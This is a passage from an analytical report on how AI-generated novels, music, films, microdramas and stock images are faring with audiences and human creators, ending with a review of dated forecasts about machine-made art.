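This fits the expectation, but the researchers don't claim that the subscription caused the difference. They had only eight genres and left out the middle ones, so few remained on each side, and those may differ in many other ways. Their sales data also don't separate purchases from subscription reading. They calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, so any borrowed copy would count at full price, although the subscriber paid nothing extra for it. Better evidence would be the number of pages subscribers read in each book,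 which Amazon already counts.

### The top of the market

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the large increase in releases had not improved the 200 most-used new books in each category and month. Below the top 200, books at a given rank were more widely used than before. If the 500th-best new romance is now better than the 500th-best used to be, keen romance readers benefit, but people who read only the most popular books do not.

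Some AI novels do sell well. The most successful novel with over 25% AI text in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample took in $643,000 on 80,431 copies in its first year, and the next 14 each took in at least $220,000. Eight titles under one author's name brought in $1.7 million. These are the amounts readers paid, before Amazon's commission, and a person may have written most of the text in some of these books. Still, authors who use a good deal of AI can succeed with a few popular novels, without publishing hundreds.

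By the second quarter of 2026, novels with at least some AI text held roughly 40% of the top 25 places that the researchers tracked in each genre. But the researchers ranked only the novels in their sample, not everything on Amazon. If the sample contained one in twenty of a genre's novels, its 25th-best seller would rank around 500th in the genre. So these results are compatible with the economists' finding that the very top has hardly changed.

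The researchers also searched the 200 top-earning novels with over 25% AI text and the 200 top earners with none for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web pages, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture." These phrases covered 41.6% of the text of the AI bestsellers, 37.2% of the human ones and 19.1% of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. By this measure, self-published human bestsellers are much closer to the AI ones than to prize fiction, which may help to explain why AI can compete with them. The researchers can't tell whether any phrase was copied from a particular book.

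### Coral Hart's account

The romance novelist Coral Hart, who has published more than 370 AI-generated books since February 2025, is the best-known person publishing at this pace. Nearly everything known about her sales comes from her. According to The Straits Times, she told AFP that she had sold more than a million copies and earned more than $1 million from them. One of her novels reached Amazon's top 100, though she aims most of them at narrow groups of readers (Whitehead, 2026, *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels*).

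Her claim of a million copies sold is hard to reconcile with earlier reporting. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that she had sold roughly 50,000 copies of her novels in a year, or about 4,000 a month. To pass a million by late October, she would have had to sell more than 100,000 a month. A hit could explain some of the jump, or she may now be counting books that subscribers borrowed. Outsiders can't check, because she keeps her pen names secret. Besides her courses, she is now launching AI software for authors, which gives her another reason to look successful.

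If Hart's account is broadly true, she is an unusual case, because few people who publish on this scale have her background. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that Hart had about 14 years in publishing and had written a few dozen romances herself before she turned to AI. She also divides the work among several systems. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose, and uses Grok for the sex scenes. Someone without that experience may do no better than the author with 456 titles and 37 ratings. Amazon allows three uploads a day, about five times Hart's pace, so its rules won't slow either of them down much.

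### Traditionally published fiction

Neither study provides much evidence about novels from established publishers. They make up about 0.3% of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, and Reimers and Waldfogel's sample of ebooks includes them but doesn't report them separately. Reimers and Waldfogel also looked at US copyright registrations, which traditional publishers routinely seek and self-published authors often don't. Registrations of books and other literary works rose only slightly, from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024.

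TechCentral.ie's *More than half of new US books now contain AI-generated elements* (2026) applies the economists' estimate to American books in general, though the estimate is based on ebooks on Amazon, where anyone can publish. The article, which draws on a study by the Dutch bank ABN Amro, also reports that bookstores still outsell digital channels. An unknown author can get a generated novel onto Amazon in a day but has to persuade bookstores to stock it.

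Established publishers have withdrawn a few novels over suspected AI use. They have also since picked up some of the self-published titles in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, though the researchers don't say whether those titles contained AI text. Authors with established publishers sell ebooks on the same site as self-published authors, so they could lose readers to cheap generated novels even if their own publishers never accept one. The sales data needed to find out whether this is happening probably exist, because the publisher that supplied the researchers' figures tracks about 500,000 titles, which account for roughly 95% of the ebooks sold on Amazon each day.

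## What has happened in music, film and images

Music services have received AI-generated work even faster than Amazon has, but their customers play very little of it. Chinese moviegoers ignored an AI feature film in the same months that people watched AI-generated serials on their phones billions of times. Human artists have lost most clearly in commercial images, where buyers choose AI pictures even when they are labeled as AI.

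### Ninety thousand tracks a day

The streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Their share of uploads first passed 50% in June 2026, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026), but they still draw 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, Wendel reports. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

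Fraud pays because services divide their royalty pool by plays. If each play earns 0.7 cents, as in the earlier example of a small streaming service, a bot that plays two-minute tracks day and night for a month would collect about $150 on a $10 subscription. The fraudster needs thousands of tracks, since one song with a million plays and no fans would attract attention. Generative systems supply those tracks for almost nothing. Many of the uploads are therefore poor evidence of what people want to hear.

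Comparing AI's share of streams with its share of new uploads makes AI music look less popular than it is, because people also play songs from earlier years. Its share of the whole catalog is a better comparison. Deezer identified about 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, or 11% of the 120 million tracks it offers. (Paste gives the share as 1%, apparently by mistake.) AI tracks get 1% to 3% of the streams, so the average AI track gets roughly a tenth to a quarter as many plays as the average track on the service, even counting plays by bots.

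Deezer doesn't recommend the AI tracks it detects, which numbered more than 42 million by August 2026. Users can still search for these tracks or follow links to them, but AI music's share of streams could be much higher if Deezer recommended it like other music. Deezer's software may also miss some AI tracks, which then count as human music.

In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks directly linked to fraud, along with any AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. Tidal has stopped paying for AI songs, and Bandcamp has banned them. The more services restrict AI music, the harder it will be to learn what listeners would choose without the restrictions.

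### AI songs in the charts

Some AI songs have found an audience. "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, a fictional country singer, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for the week of November 8, 2025. Spotify's credits name Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as its creator, according to WDEF's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). But that chart counts only paid downloads, and a song needs about a thousand to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). The blogger Tim Green, in *Chart Success Without Artists*, puts the song's total at about 3,000, or roughly $3,000 in sales at a dollar each.

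The song's streaming figures are more impressive, with more than 3.6 million plays on Spotify and 2.3 million monthly listeners for Breaking Rust. At 0.7 cents a play, the song would earn about $25,000. Five musicians and a producer couldn't live on their shares of that, but it is a good return for one person whose song cost almost nothing to make.

Xania Monet, the AI singer who made a Billboard radio chart, also reached number 21 on Hot Gospel Songs with "Let Go, Let God," according to Pulse Nigeria's *The Number One Song on Billboard Country Chart Is by an AI-Artist* (2025). Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* reports that she has a manager and a multimillion-dollar record deal. The deal is some evidence of demand, since a company is risking its own money.

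Songs made with AI have done better still outside the United States. In January 2026, "I Know, You're Not Mine," by a singer called Jacub, topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden. It was then excluded from the country's official chart because Jacub turned out to be an AI creation (Milmo, *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts*, 2026). In Australia, a producer used AI vocals and drums to make a new version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer." It spent 16 weeks on the industry association's top 20 Australian singles chart and peaked at number two in May, according to PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026).

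These two hits are much better evidence of popularity than 3,000 downloads, but both involved a good deal of human work. People wrote "Like a Prayer" and made it famous decades ago, and Jacub's song is only partly AI-generated. Neither shows that AI can produce a national hit from a one-sentence prompt. Many of Jacub's listeners became fans before they knew about the AI, so his success shows that they liked the song, but not that they would have chosen it had they known.

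Chart compilers have responded by restricting AI-generated music. From the chart dated August 31, 2026, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) excludes wholly AI-generated tracks but still admits recordings whose makers used AI as a supporting tool, according to DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026). A song with a human composer, a human producer and an AI-generated voice is hard to classify under that rule. In the United States, the song "I Run" was held back from the main pop chart, where it would have been the first AI song, according to the music blog DJRobBlog.

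In July the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed rules for charts worldwide. A song would qualify only if a human had mainly created it, any AI tool involved had a license for the music in its training data, and nobody had manipulated its streams. Leading independent labels also back common standards (Houghton, 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*). The licensing condition would also have a commercial effect, rewarding musicians for using tools whose makers have reached agreements with the labels. Universal has settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio, and Warner has settled with both Udio and Suno.

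Rules like these make charts less reliable evidence of demand. If no fully AI-generated song appears on the Australian chart in 2027, it will be because of ARIA's rule, regardless of what Australians are listening to.

### Two films in theaters

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science fiction thriller whose actors, voices and backdrops are all AI-generated, opened in Chinese cinemas on October 23, 2026. It still took nearly 100 people more than two years to make, at a cost of about $1.5 million, according to The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026). That is about $7,500 per person per year, so most of them probably worked on the film part time, or the company left some salaries out of the total.

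Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the first day. On the morning of the release, the ticketing platform Maoyan forecast total takings of less than 150,000 yuan, about $22,000. Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, reports that the film had taken an estimated $180,000 by the following Monday. That was about eight times the forecast but only 12% of the budget, before the cinemas take their share. Even if there were no screenings after the first day, the average was about 120 yuan per screening. Tickets cost at least 20 yuan, so the average audience was at most six people.

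Zack London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an anthology of four stories with generated images but human voices and music, opened in Los Angeles on December 4. About 31 people worked 60-hour weeks on it for a year, which adds up to more than 90,000 hours. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) reports that its first viewers had mixed opinions. The Los Angeles run ends on December 10, and the film's box office will mean little until its wide release on January 22, 2027.

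The film's producers seem to think audiences care who makes a movie. Inquisitr reports that Edward Saatchi, who runs the AI studio Fable, told theater owners the film is "human-made," with a human story and team, and presents it to them as animation. But in November the Motion Picture Academy ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because the Academy's rules define animation as a human craft.

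Two films are too few to show whether people will pay to see AI movies. Plenty of science fiction films made entirely by people also lose money, and nobody knows what a conventional film with the budget and story of *Sanxingdui* would have earned. It's also unclear whether people stayed away because AI made the film or because it didn't look good. Iris Yang, who saw a free preview, told AFP that she wouldn't have paid for a ticket but might pay for an AI film that matched *Avatar*. Her objection was to the quality, which better software could improve. But *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) points out that an animated film that cost $200 became a hit in China earlier in 2026. Chinese audiences will evidently pay to see a cheap film if they like it, so a lack of polish can't fully explain why people stayed away.

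London's film, by contrast, could succeed for reasons unrelated to AI. He has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, an audience he built with AI-generated science fiction clips. The film's trailer has drawn 16 million views, according to Takahashi (2026), in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, and its release strategy follows that of *Iron Lung*, a hit horror film by the YouTuber Markiplier. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, suggests that the film could be a test case for how audiences receive AI movies, but strong sales in January would also depend on how many of London's followers buy tickets. The useful comparison would be with other internet creators' first films, measured in tickets sold per follower.

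### Serials made for phones

AI has done far better in microdramas, which are serials with very short episodes made for apps like TikTok. More than 120,000 came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, and over 95% of them were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier, according to figures from the Chinese business magazine *Caixin* cited by Ganglani. One can cost as little as $3,000, which is 1/500 of the budget of *Sanxingdui*.

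AI-generated short dramas drew more than 200 billion views in September 2026 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, The New Indian Express reports. That is more than 140 views for each of China's 1.4 billion people in one month. A view may be only a few seconds of a video that started automatically, and one serial can have dozens of episodes, so the number of stories watched to the end could be far smaller. Even allowing generously for this, it is the largest audience for AI-generated fiction in the evidence for this report.

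The 95% is a share of what companies release, and Deezer's figures show that this can differ greatly from what people choose. For actors and crews, the number of conventional microdramas companies still make matters more. If 95% of 120,000 are AI-generated, about 6,000 are not. Without knowing how many came out in a typical quarter before AI, one can't tell whether 6,000 is a large drop or about the same as before.

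Price is the simplest explanation for why the same public would watch AI serials by the billion but skip an AI film. One user of the Chinese social network Weibo thought that *Sanxingdui* could become "legendary" if it were free to stream but that people wouldn't pay to see it. Viewers also watch a microdrama a minute or two at a time and can swipe to the next if they dislike it, whereas a moviegoer has to choose a film in advance, travel to it and sit through it. Stanley Rosen, a professor at the University of Southern California who studies Chinese film, told Ganglani that the public generally accepts AI in short films but is highly skeptical about it in major features. He expects AI features to end up on streaming services instead.

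### A marketplace that let AI in

The best evidence on what happens to human sellers comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces for them. The marketplace announced in December 2022 that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labeled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. Buyers can see the labels and filter AI images out. Every image has the same price, and artists get a third of the net price, or $1 an image on a plan that costs $30 for ten.

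What makes the study valuable is a ban. For legal reasons the platform doesn't allow AI images that contain real brands, so sellers could offer generated tennis balls but no generated Starbucks cups. Goldberg and Lam divided the site into 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search term, of which 395 were for brands. They then compared the two kinds of market before and after the change:

*effect of AI = change in markets open to AI − change in markets closed to AI*

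Anything that affected the whole site, such as a recession or a new search page, would change both terms and cancel out. If the number of new human-made images fell by 25% in the open markets and by 5% in the closed ones, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of about 20%.

The researchers have since given revised estimates in an abstract for a May 2026 talk in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The table shows both versions.

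| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Some accounts give smaller increases for 2025. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win*, reports 78% more images and 39% more sales, as does the paper's own introduction. Those numbers are changes in natural logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. Converted to percentages, the increases are 119% for images (*e*^0.786 − 1) and 48% for sales (*e*^0.39 − 1).

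In both versions the market grew while human sellers lost more than a quarter of their sales, so AI images did not only serve customers whom nobody had served before. Buyers kept buying AI images even though the images were labeled and cost the same as human ones. In the label experiments, by contrast, people often rated a work lower when they thought AI had made it. Most of the buyers wanted an image to put beside an article or in a pamphlet, and they may feel differently about a picture for their own wall.

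By the 2026 estimates, sales of human-made images fell 28% and the number of artists making them fell 29%, so average sales per artist barely changed. Goldberg and Lam think that mostly weaker sellers stopped, because the quality of new human-made images rose slightly. If so, the artists who remained must have been selling less than they used to, or the average would have risen. Some of the artists who left this group had started using AI, so they did not necessarily lose income.

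Prices didn't change, so buyers gained through choice. To measure quality, the researchers trained a statistical model on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell, then used it to score the new ones. In 2026 they estimated that quality rose by 10% overall. In 2025 they found that AI had widened the range of images on offer, but in the new abstract they describe AI images as heavily concentrated in a few areas, with human artists moving into niches to avoid them.

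New human-made images fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from anyone recognizable, and by 23% in the other markets. AI images took over very small markets almost entirely.

The estimates of harm could be too high for two reasons. First, human artists were already uploading about 14% fewer images to the open markets in the first six months after the announcement, before the policy took effect. Some may have left in protest or because they expected sales to fall, rather than because they had lost customers to a competitor. Second, buyers may have begun to generate their own pictures of tennis balls, which would reduce human sales in the open markets even if no AI images were sold there. Goldberg and Lam consider this less likely because customers pay the platform mainly for pictures with clear legal rights. For photographers, it makes little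 difference whether a customer bought from an AI seller or generated the picture herself.

### Illustrators, translators and freelancers

Image generators also seem to have affected artists on Pixiv, a large site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who were on the site before a well-known image generator came out and didn't adopt AI as a main tool. After the launch, illustrators posted significantly less and received fewer bookmarks. Bookmarks are the site's measure of viewers' attention, which many artists need to earn money from their work. Artists who draw comics were less affected. A comic needs the same characters in the same style from panel to panel, which was difficult to achieve with image generators.

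The researchers also compared illustrators by what they drew. Many Pixiv artists draw characters from existing series such as Pokémon, and AI users posted far more pictures for some series than for others. Illustrators who worked on the series with the most AI pictures cut their own posts the most, which makes direct competition a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in the site. The illustrators most exposed to AI also spread their work over more series and avoided the tags that AI users favored, much as the stock photographers moved into niches.

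Studies of freelance marketplaces, where clients post jobs and workers bid for them, come closer to measuring income than bookmarks do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes several. Hui and colleagues found that image generators significantly reduced employment and earnings for freelancers in artistic trades, including highly rated ones. Another study estimated that postings for image creation fell by 17%. If no freelancer left, the number competing for each remaining job would rise by about a fifth (1 ÷ 0.83 = 1.20), so those who kept finding work may have had to accept less for it.

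Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for translators and writers fell significantly, most sharply for short-term jobs. Clients may be using chatbots for the tasks that are easiest to delegate and check, such as product descriptions, and still hiring people for longer assignments. In jobs where AI helps the worker, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled people and fell for beginners.

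These results come from online marketplaces, which attract clients who want something quickly and cheaply. An illustrator with a publisher and an agent gets work in other ways and might not have noticed any change. The studies also don't follow workers who leave a platform, so they can't show whether those workers found better-paid work or none.

### Functional work and work people seek by name

The human artists who have lost the most so far sell functional work, which customers buy for a purpose that any adequate version would serve. A stock photograph of a tennis ball is the clearest example, and short translations and product descriptions are similar.

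Talent protects people in this kind of market less than one might hope. Hui and colleagues found losses even among the best freelancers, perhaps because a client who needs one adequate picture gains little from an excellent one. The illustrators on Pixiv show that having an audience may not be enough either, if the audience came for a character rather than the artist. Someone searching for Pikachu will often accept an AI picture of Pikachu, so artists are protected only when people look for them by name.

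People watch microdramas for pleasure, so they aren't functional in the way a leaflet picture is, but viewers mostly watch whatever the app offers next and seldom look for a particular writer or director. Background music probably works similarly. Entertainment of this sort seems as exposed to AI as commercial work, provided it is free or nearly free and easy to abandon.

People spend more money and time on a feature film or a novel from a bookstore, so they want some reason to expect that it will be good, and a familiar name is one. That should help established artists, but not necessarily those who avoid AI, because a name can sell AI work too. London's followers know how he makes his films, and Madonna's fame presumably helped the Australian version of "Like a Prayer." Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, credible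 proof of origin becomes economically important.

Some of the current protection could also be temporary. Comic artists on Pixiv did better than illustrators because image generators couldn't keep a character consistent, but microdrama companies now release more than a thousand AI serials a day, each of which has to keep its characters recognizable across episodes. Legal releases will help photographers of people only as long as platforms require them.

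Functional work often pays for artists' other work, so losing it could eventually reduce that too. Readers and collectors might not notice for a while, since the artists they already know would still be working.

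## How dated forecasts of machine-made art have come out

People have been predicting that a machine will soon write good music or make a good film for almost as long as AI research has existed. Some of them named a date, so one can check how they did. The table lists nine of the best-known forecasts. One row comes from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

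| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI researchers, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979 | No program will write beautiful music until programs have emotions like ours | None | Hofstadter came to doubt it |
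| Ray Kurzweil, inventor, 1999 | People will take virtual artists seriously in all the arts | 2019 | Too vague to mark |
| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford researchers, 2013 | Writers and fine artists have jobs that computers are very unlikely to take over | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Open, but AI reached this work early |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI will write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and fools plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Came true about three years early |
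| Joe Russo, film director, April 2023 | AI will be able to create a movie | April 2025 | True of some movies, false of a convincing one |
| Jeffrey Katzenberg, film executive, November 2023 | A world-class animated film will take less than 10% of the work it once did | November 2026 | Small crews made films, but not world-class ones |
| Elon Musk, October 2025 | His company's AI, Grok, will make a movie that is "at least watchable" | End of 2026 | Too vague to mark |
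| Elon Musk, July 2026 | Grok will make a full-length film of the *Odyssey* | End of 2026 | Seven minutes by late October |

All nine forecasts are about what machines would be able to do. Katzenberg's has obvious consequences for animators, but he predicted how much work a film would need, not how many people would lose their jobs. Forecasts that machines will displace artists tend to have later dates, and none of the firm dates has arrived yet.

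### Music

Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write music of considerable aesthetic value, according to a quotation in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They had some reason for confidence about the music, because the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and a competent judge had called the result aesthetically interesting.

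That program picked notes partly at random and kept only those that obeyed rules of classical harmony and counterpoint, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts*. Critics had not accepted any computer as a serious composer by 1967. The chess forecast came true in 1997, 30 years late.

That same year, a mailing-list post by Sullivan (1997), titled *Music*, relayed Anders Sandberg's suggestion that the music forecast had also come true late. The composer David Cope had written a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, which studied a composer's works and produced new ones in the same style. Sandberg thought EMI could probably fool some people in a blind test but considered it computer-assisted composition. Fooling listeners with imitation Bach is also different from winning critics' admiration, so it is debatable whether EMI fulfilled the forecast.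 Hutson (2003), in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, asked several composers what they thought of EMI's music.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that a program would one day write beautiful music, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. He gave no date, but a program without emotions that wrote beautiful music would prove him wrong whenever it appeared. The program EMI's imitation of Chopin shook him so much that he later wrote an essay about trying not to flinch at it.

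Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2019 virtual artists would be emerging in all the arts and would be taken seriously. Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500 in 2018, but hardly anyone in 2019 could have named a machine novelist. Kurzweil didn't say how much recognition would be enough to fulfill the prediction.

### The forecast that creative work would go last

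Frey and Osborne made the opposite mistake and rated creative jobs as unlikely to be automated. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated the chance that computers could take over the work in each of 702 occupations. They put telemarketers at 99%, and writers, authors and fine artists at about 4%. They treated creativity as one of the main obstacles to automation, and expected such jobs to be safe until engineers overcame it.

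Ten years after Frey and Osborne's forecast, Brian Uzzi wrote in Kellogg Insight that the expectation that AI would hit mundane jobs first "may be more wrong than anyone had imagined." He was responding to a single song that imitated Drake, but losses in stock images and freelance illustration have since supported him. Frey and Osborne can still say that nobody has automated the whole job of a novelist or painter, and that their forecast runs until about 2033. But their estimates were for whole jobs, and clients buy pictures and translations one at a time, so an illustrator can lose most of her customers to a system that couldn't do half of her work.

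The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed also expected AI to take decades to surpass people in the arts. They gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at retail work by 2031, at writing a best-selling book by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. Their date for high-school essays was 2026, but chatbots could already write good ones by 2023.

The World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* reports that surveyed experts expected AI to imitate a given artist well enough to fool experienced listeners by 2027 and to write a song good enough for the US Top 40 by 2028. "Heart on My Sleeve" came close to the first in 2023, but a person wrote the song and only the voices were AI-generated. AI songs have been national hits in Sweden and Australia, also with human help. "I Run" never reached the main American chart. The second forecast is only that a song will be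 *good enough* for the Top 40, so a chart ban on AI songs wouldn't make it false, but would leave no chart position to check.

These dates are less precise than they look. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 20 researchers' 2016 estimates of when AI would have a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 song. The median was 10 years, or 2026, but the answers ranged from 2 years to 50. For a 90% chance, the median was 20 years. A researcher who gave even odds for 2026 isn't wrong if the year ends without such a song. Forecasts like these can only be judged as a group, by checking whether about half of the predicted events happened by their even-odds dates.

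The survey also asked when AI would outperform people at every task. In 2016, researchers gave even odds of this by about 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the date as 2060 in the 2022 round and 2047 in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The forecast hardly moved during six years of fast progress, then moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT's release between those two rounds let everyone see the results, so it seems to follow events more than anticipate them. The forecast for when AI could produce a song that passes for a popular musician's barely changed. In 2023, researchers gave at least even odds of this by 2028.

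### Russo's two years

At a film festival in April 2023, an interviewer asked Joe Russo, co-director of *Avengers: Endgame*, how many years it would be before AI could create a movie. He replied, "Two years?", according to JOE.ie's *In 10 years you'll go*. The A.V. Club's *Avengers: Endgame director Joe Russo expects a fully AI movie within two years* dropped the question mark and set a higher standard, reporting that he meant a film "so convincing you don't even know it's AI."

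Russo also imagined coming home after a rough day and asking a streaming service for a 90-minute romantic comedy starring lifelike versions of himself and Marilyn Monroe. He gave no date for that, saying "How quickly we get there, I don't know" in the extract in Slashdot's *Avengers' Joe Russo Says Movies Soon Will Be Made By AI*.

If any feature-length film with generated pictures counts, Russo's forecast came true nine months early. Hooroo Jackson released the animated feature *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* in July 2024, on a budget of $405, according to PR Newswire's *From $405 Budget to Cinematic Revolution* (2024). He drafted the script with chatbots, generated 17,000 still images and then animated them. Tom Paton's *Where the Robots Grow* followed soon after, with a human script and human voices. BFI's *2024* (2024) reports that critics panned both films for their scripts but liked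 the pictures.

On April 22, 2025, as the two years ran out, India's film board certified *Love You*, a Kannada-language musical with 15 AI-generated performers and a dozen songs, according to The Week's *How a Kannada priest set out to make India's first certified AI* (2025). Two people made it with about 30 AI applications for £9,500 and planned to show it on one screen, Eastern Eye reports.

Russo's forecast was about 18 months too early if it meant a film that plays widely in theaters. *Sanxingdui* opened across China in October 2026, and London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* reached Los Angeles six weeks later. Neither qualifies if the film must pass for an ordinary one, as The A.V. Club's version of the forecast requires.

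If AI has to do the creating on its own, as in the Marilyn Monroe example, the forecast is still false, because nearly 100 people worked on *Sanxingdui* and about 31 on London's film. *Dreams of Violets*, a film about the killing of thousands of Iranians in January 2026, comes closer. The 2026 Tribeca Festival accepted it, and its two first-time directors made it in two months for less than $2,000, according to *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, an announcement by their company, Fountain 0. But the directors still had to make the film rather than just order it.

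On the third anniversary of Russo's forecast, Landymore wrote in *Three Years Ago Today* that "nothing even close to an AI-generated blockbuster" had reached theaters. That was true, but Russo hadn't used the word "blockbuster." Landymore also wrote that AI was nowhere near good enough to generate entire movies, although Jackson had already released one.

Audiences haven't switched to such films, though Russo hadn't predicted that they would. *Sanxingdui* earned back only a small part of its cost. In the same year, Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, known for its real locations and practical effects, earned $1.79 billion worldwide. Russo was partly right about what AI could do, but anyone who took his forecast to mean the end of human filmmaking was wrong about the audience.

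### Ten percent of what

At a panel in Singapore on November 9, 2023, Jeffrey Katzenberg, who used to run DreamWorks Animation, said a world-class animated movie used to take 500 artists five years. He added, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now." Cartoon Brew reported this as a forecast about labor and time in *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*, while TheWrap reported it as a forecast about cost in *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*.

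Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 years of work. If he meant that total labor would fall to a tenth, the target is 250 years. If he meant that both the crew and the schedule would shrink to a tenth, 50 artists would finish in six months, which is only 25 years of work. London's crew of 31 worked 60-hour weeks for a year, or about 47 ordinary working years. The crew of *Sanxingdui* worked at most a little over 200. Both films therefore meet the 250-year target but miss the 25-year one.

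These films don't settle Katzenberg's forecast, which was about world-class ones. *Sanxingdui* flopped, and the first viewers of London's film disagreed about it. To prove him right, a crew of that size would have to make a film that critics and audiences rank with DreamWorks's best.

AI has cut some film work by more than 90%. Disney took months to recreate the late actor Peter Cushing for a *Star Wars* film in 2016, while Christian Darkin did it alone in three days for a 2024 documentary, according to BFI. But one fast task doesn't make a fast film:

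*total saving = share of the work AI speeds up × how much it cuts that share*

If such effects make up a fifth of a film's labor and AI cuts that labor by 90%, the film needs only 18% less work. To cut the total by 90%, AI would have to reduce the work on nearly every task by that much, including tasks people keep doing because they like to make the decisions themselves.

Even if AI cut the labor in each film by the full 90%, the number of animation jobs would still depend on how many films studios make. Studios would need to make ten times as many to keep everyone employed. Katzenberg thought AI would open storytelling to artists who never had access to it before, which might raise the number of films, but he didn't predict by how much.

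### Musk's dates

Musk predicted in October 2025 that Grok would make a watchable movie by the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027," according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's AI fuelled fever dream gets even hotter*. He didn't say who would judge the movies. In July 2026, he made a promise that was easier to check. After criticizing the casting of Christopher Nolan's *Odyssey*, he said that Grok's video tool would make a "historically accurate" full-length version before the year ended, Variety India (2026) reported.

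By late October, Musk's company had released one seven-minute episode, made with the director Dev Walker and the AI studio Wonder Studios. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film* that viewers mocked its abrupt cuts, plastic-looking characters and modern English, though some saw a promising start. To complete a 90-minute film, the makers would have to finish 83 more minutes in about nine weeks, after releasing seven in roughly three months. They may have been working on several episodes at once, so Musk could still meet the deadline, but it looks unlikely.

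Elon Musk's forecast about audiences is more important. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "most of what people consume in five or six years, maybe sooner than that," would be AI-generated, according to The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk predicts phones and apps will be obsolete in five years*. This displacement forecast comes due between late 2030 and late 2031.

The result will depend on how one measures consumption. If someone watches a two-hour film with a human cast and 60 one-minute AI-generated clips, AI accounts for 98% of the items watched but only a third of the viewing time. Musk's forecast may already be close to true of some phone apps when measured by views, but it is much further off by hours or money spent.

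ARY News' *Elon Musk predicts AI will dominate media content by 2026* (2025) attributes to Musk the bolder forecast that AI would generate over 90% of new digital content by 2026. I would not hold him to it, because the article calls the Grok-3 model "upcoming" months after its release, so its other details may be unreliable. The forecast concerns what people publish, not what they watch, and even by that measure it holds for Chinese microdramas but not for uploads to Deezer.

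### Why the forecasts went wrong

The forecasts that were too early were mostly about long works, and those that were too late were mostly about short ones. A film has to keep the same faces and a plot that makes sense for 90 minutes, while a school essay or a picture needs to be coherent only briefly. Frey and Osborne and the surveyed researchers seem to have asked how much creativity a job demands of a person. For a generative system, the number of examples it can learn from and the harm its failures do probably matter more. The internet is full of stories and pictures, and someone who dislikes a generated picture can ask for another, whereas a surgeon can't simply redo a failed operation.

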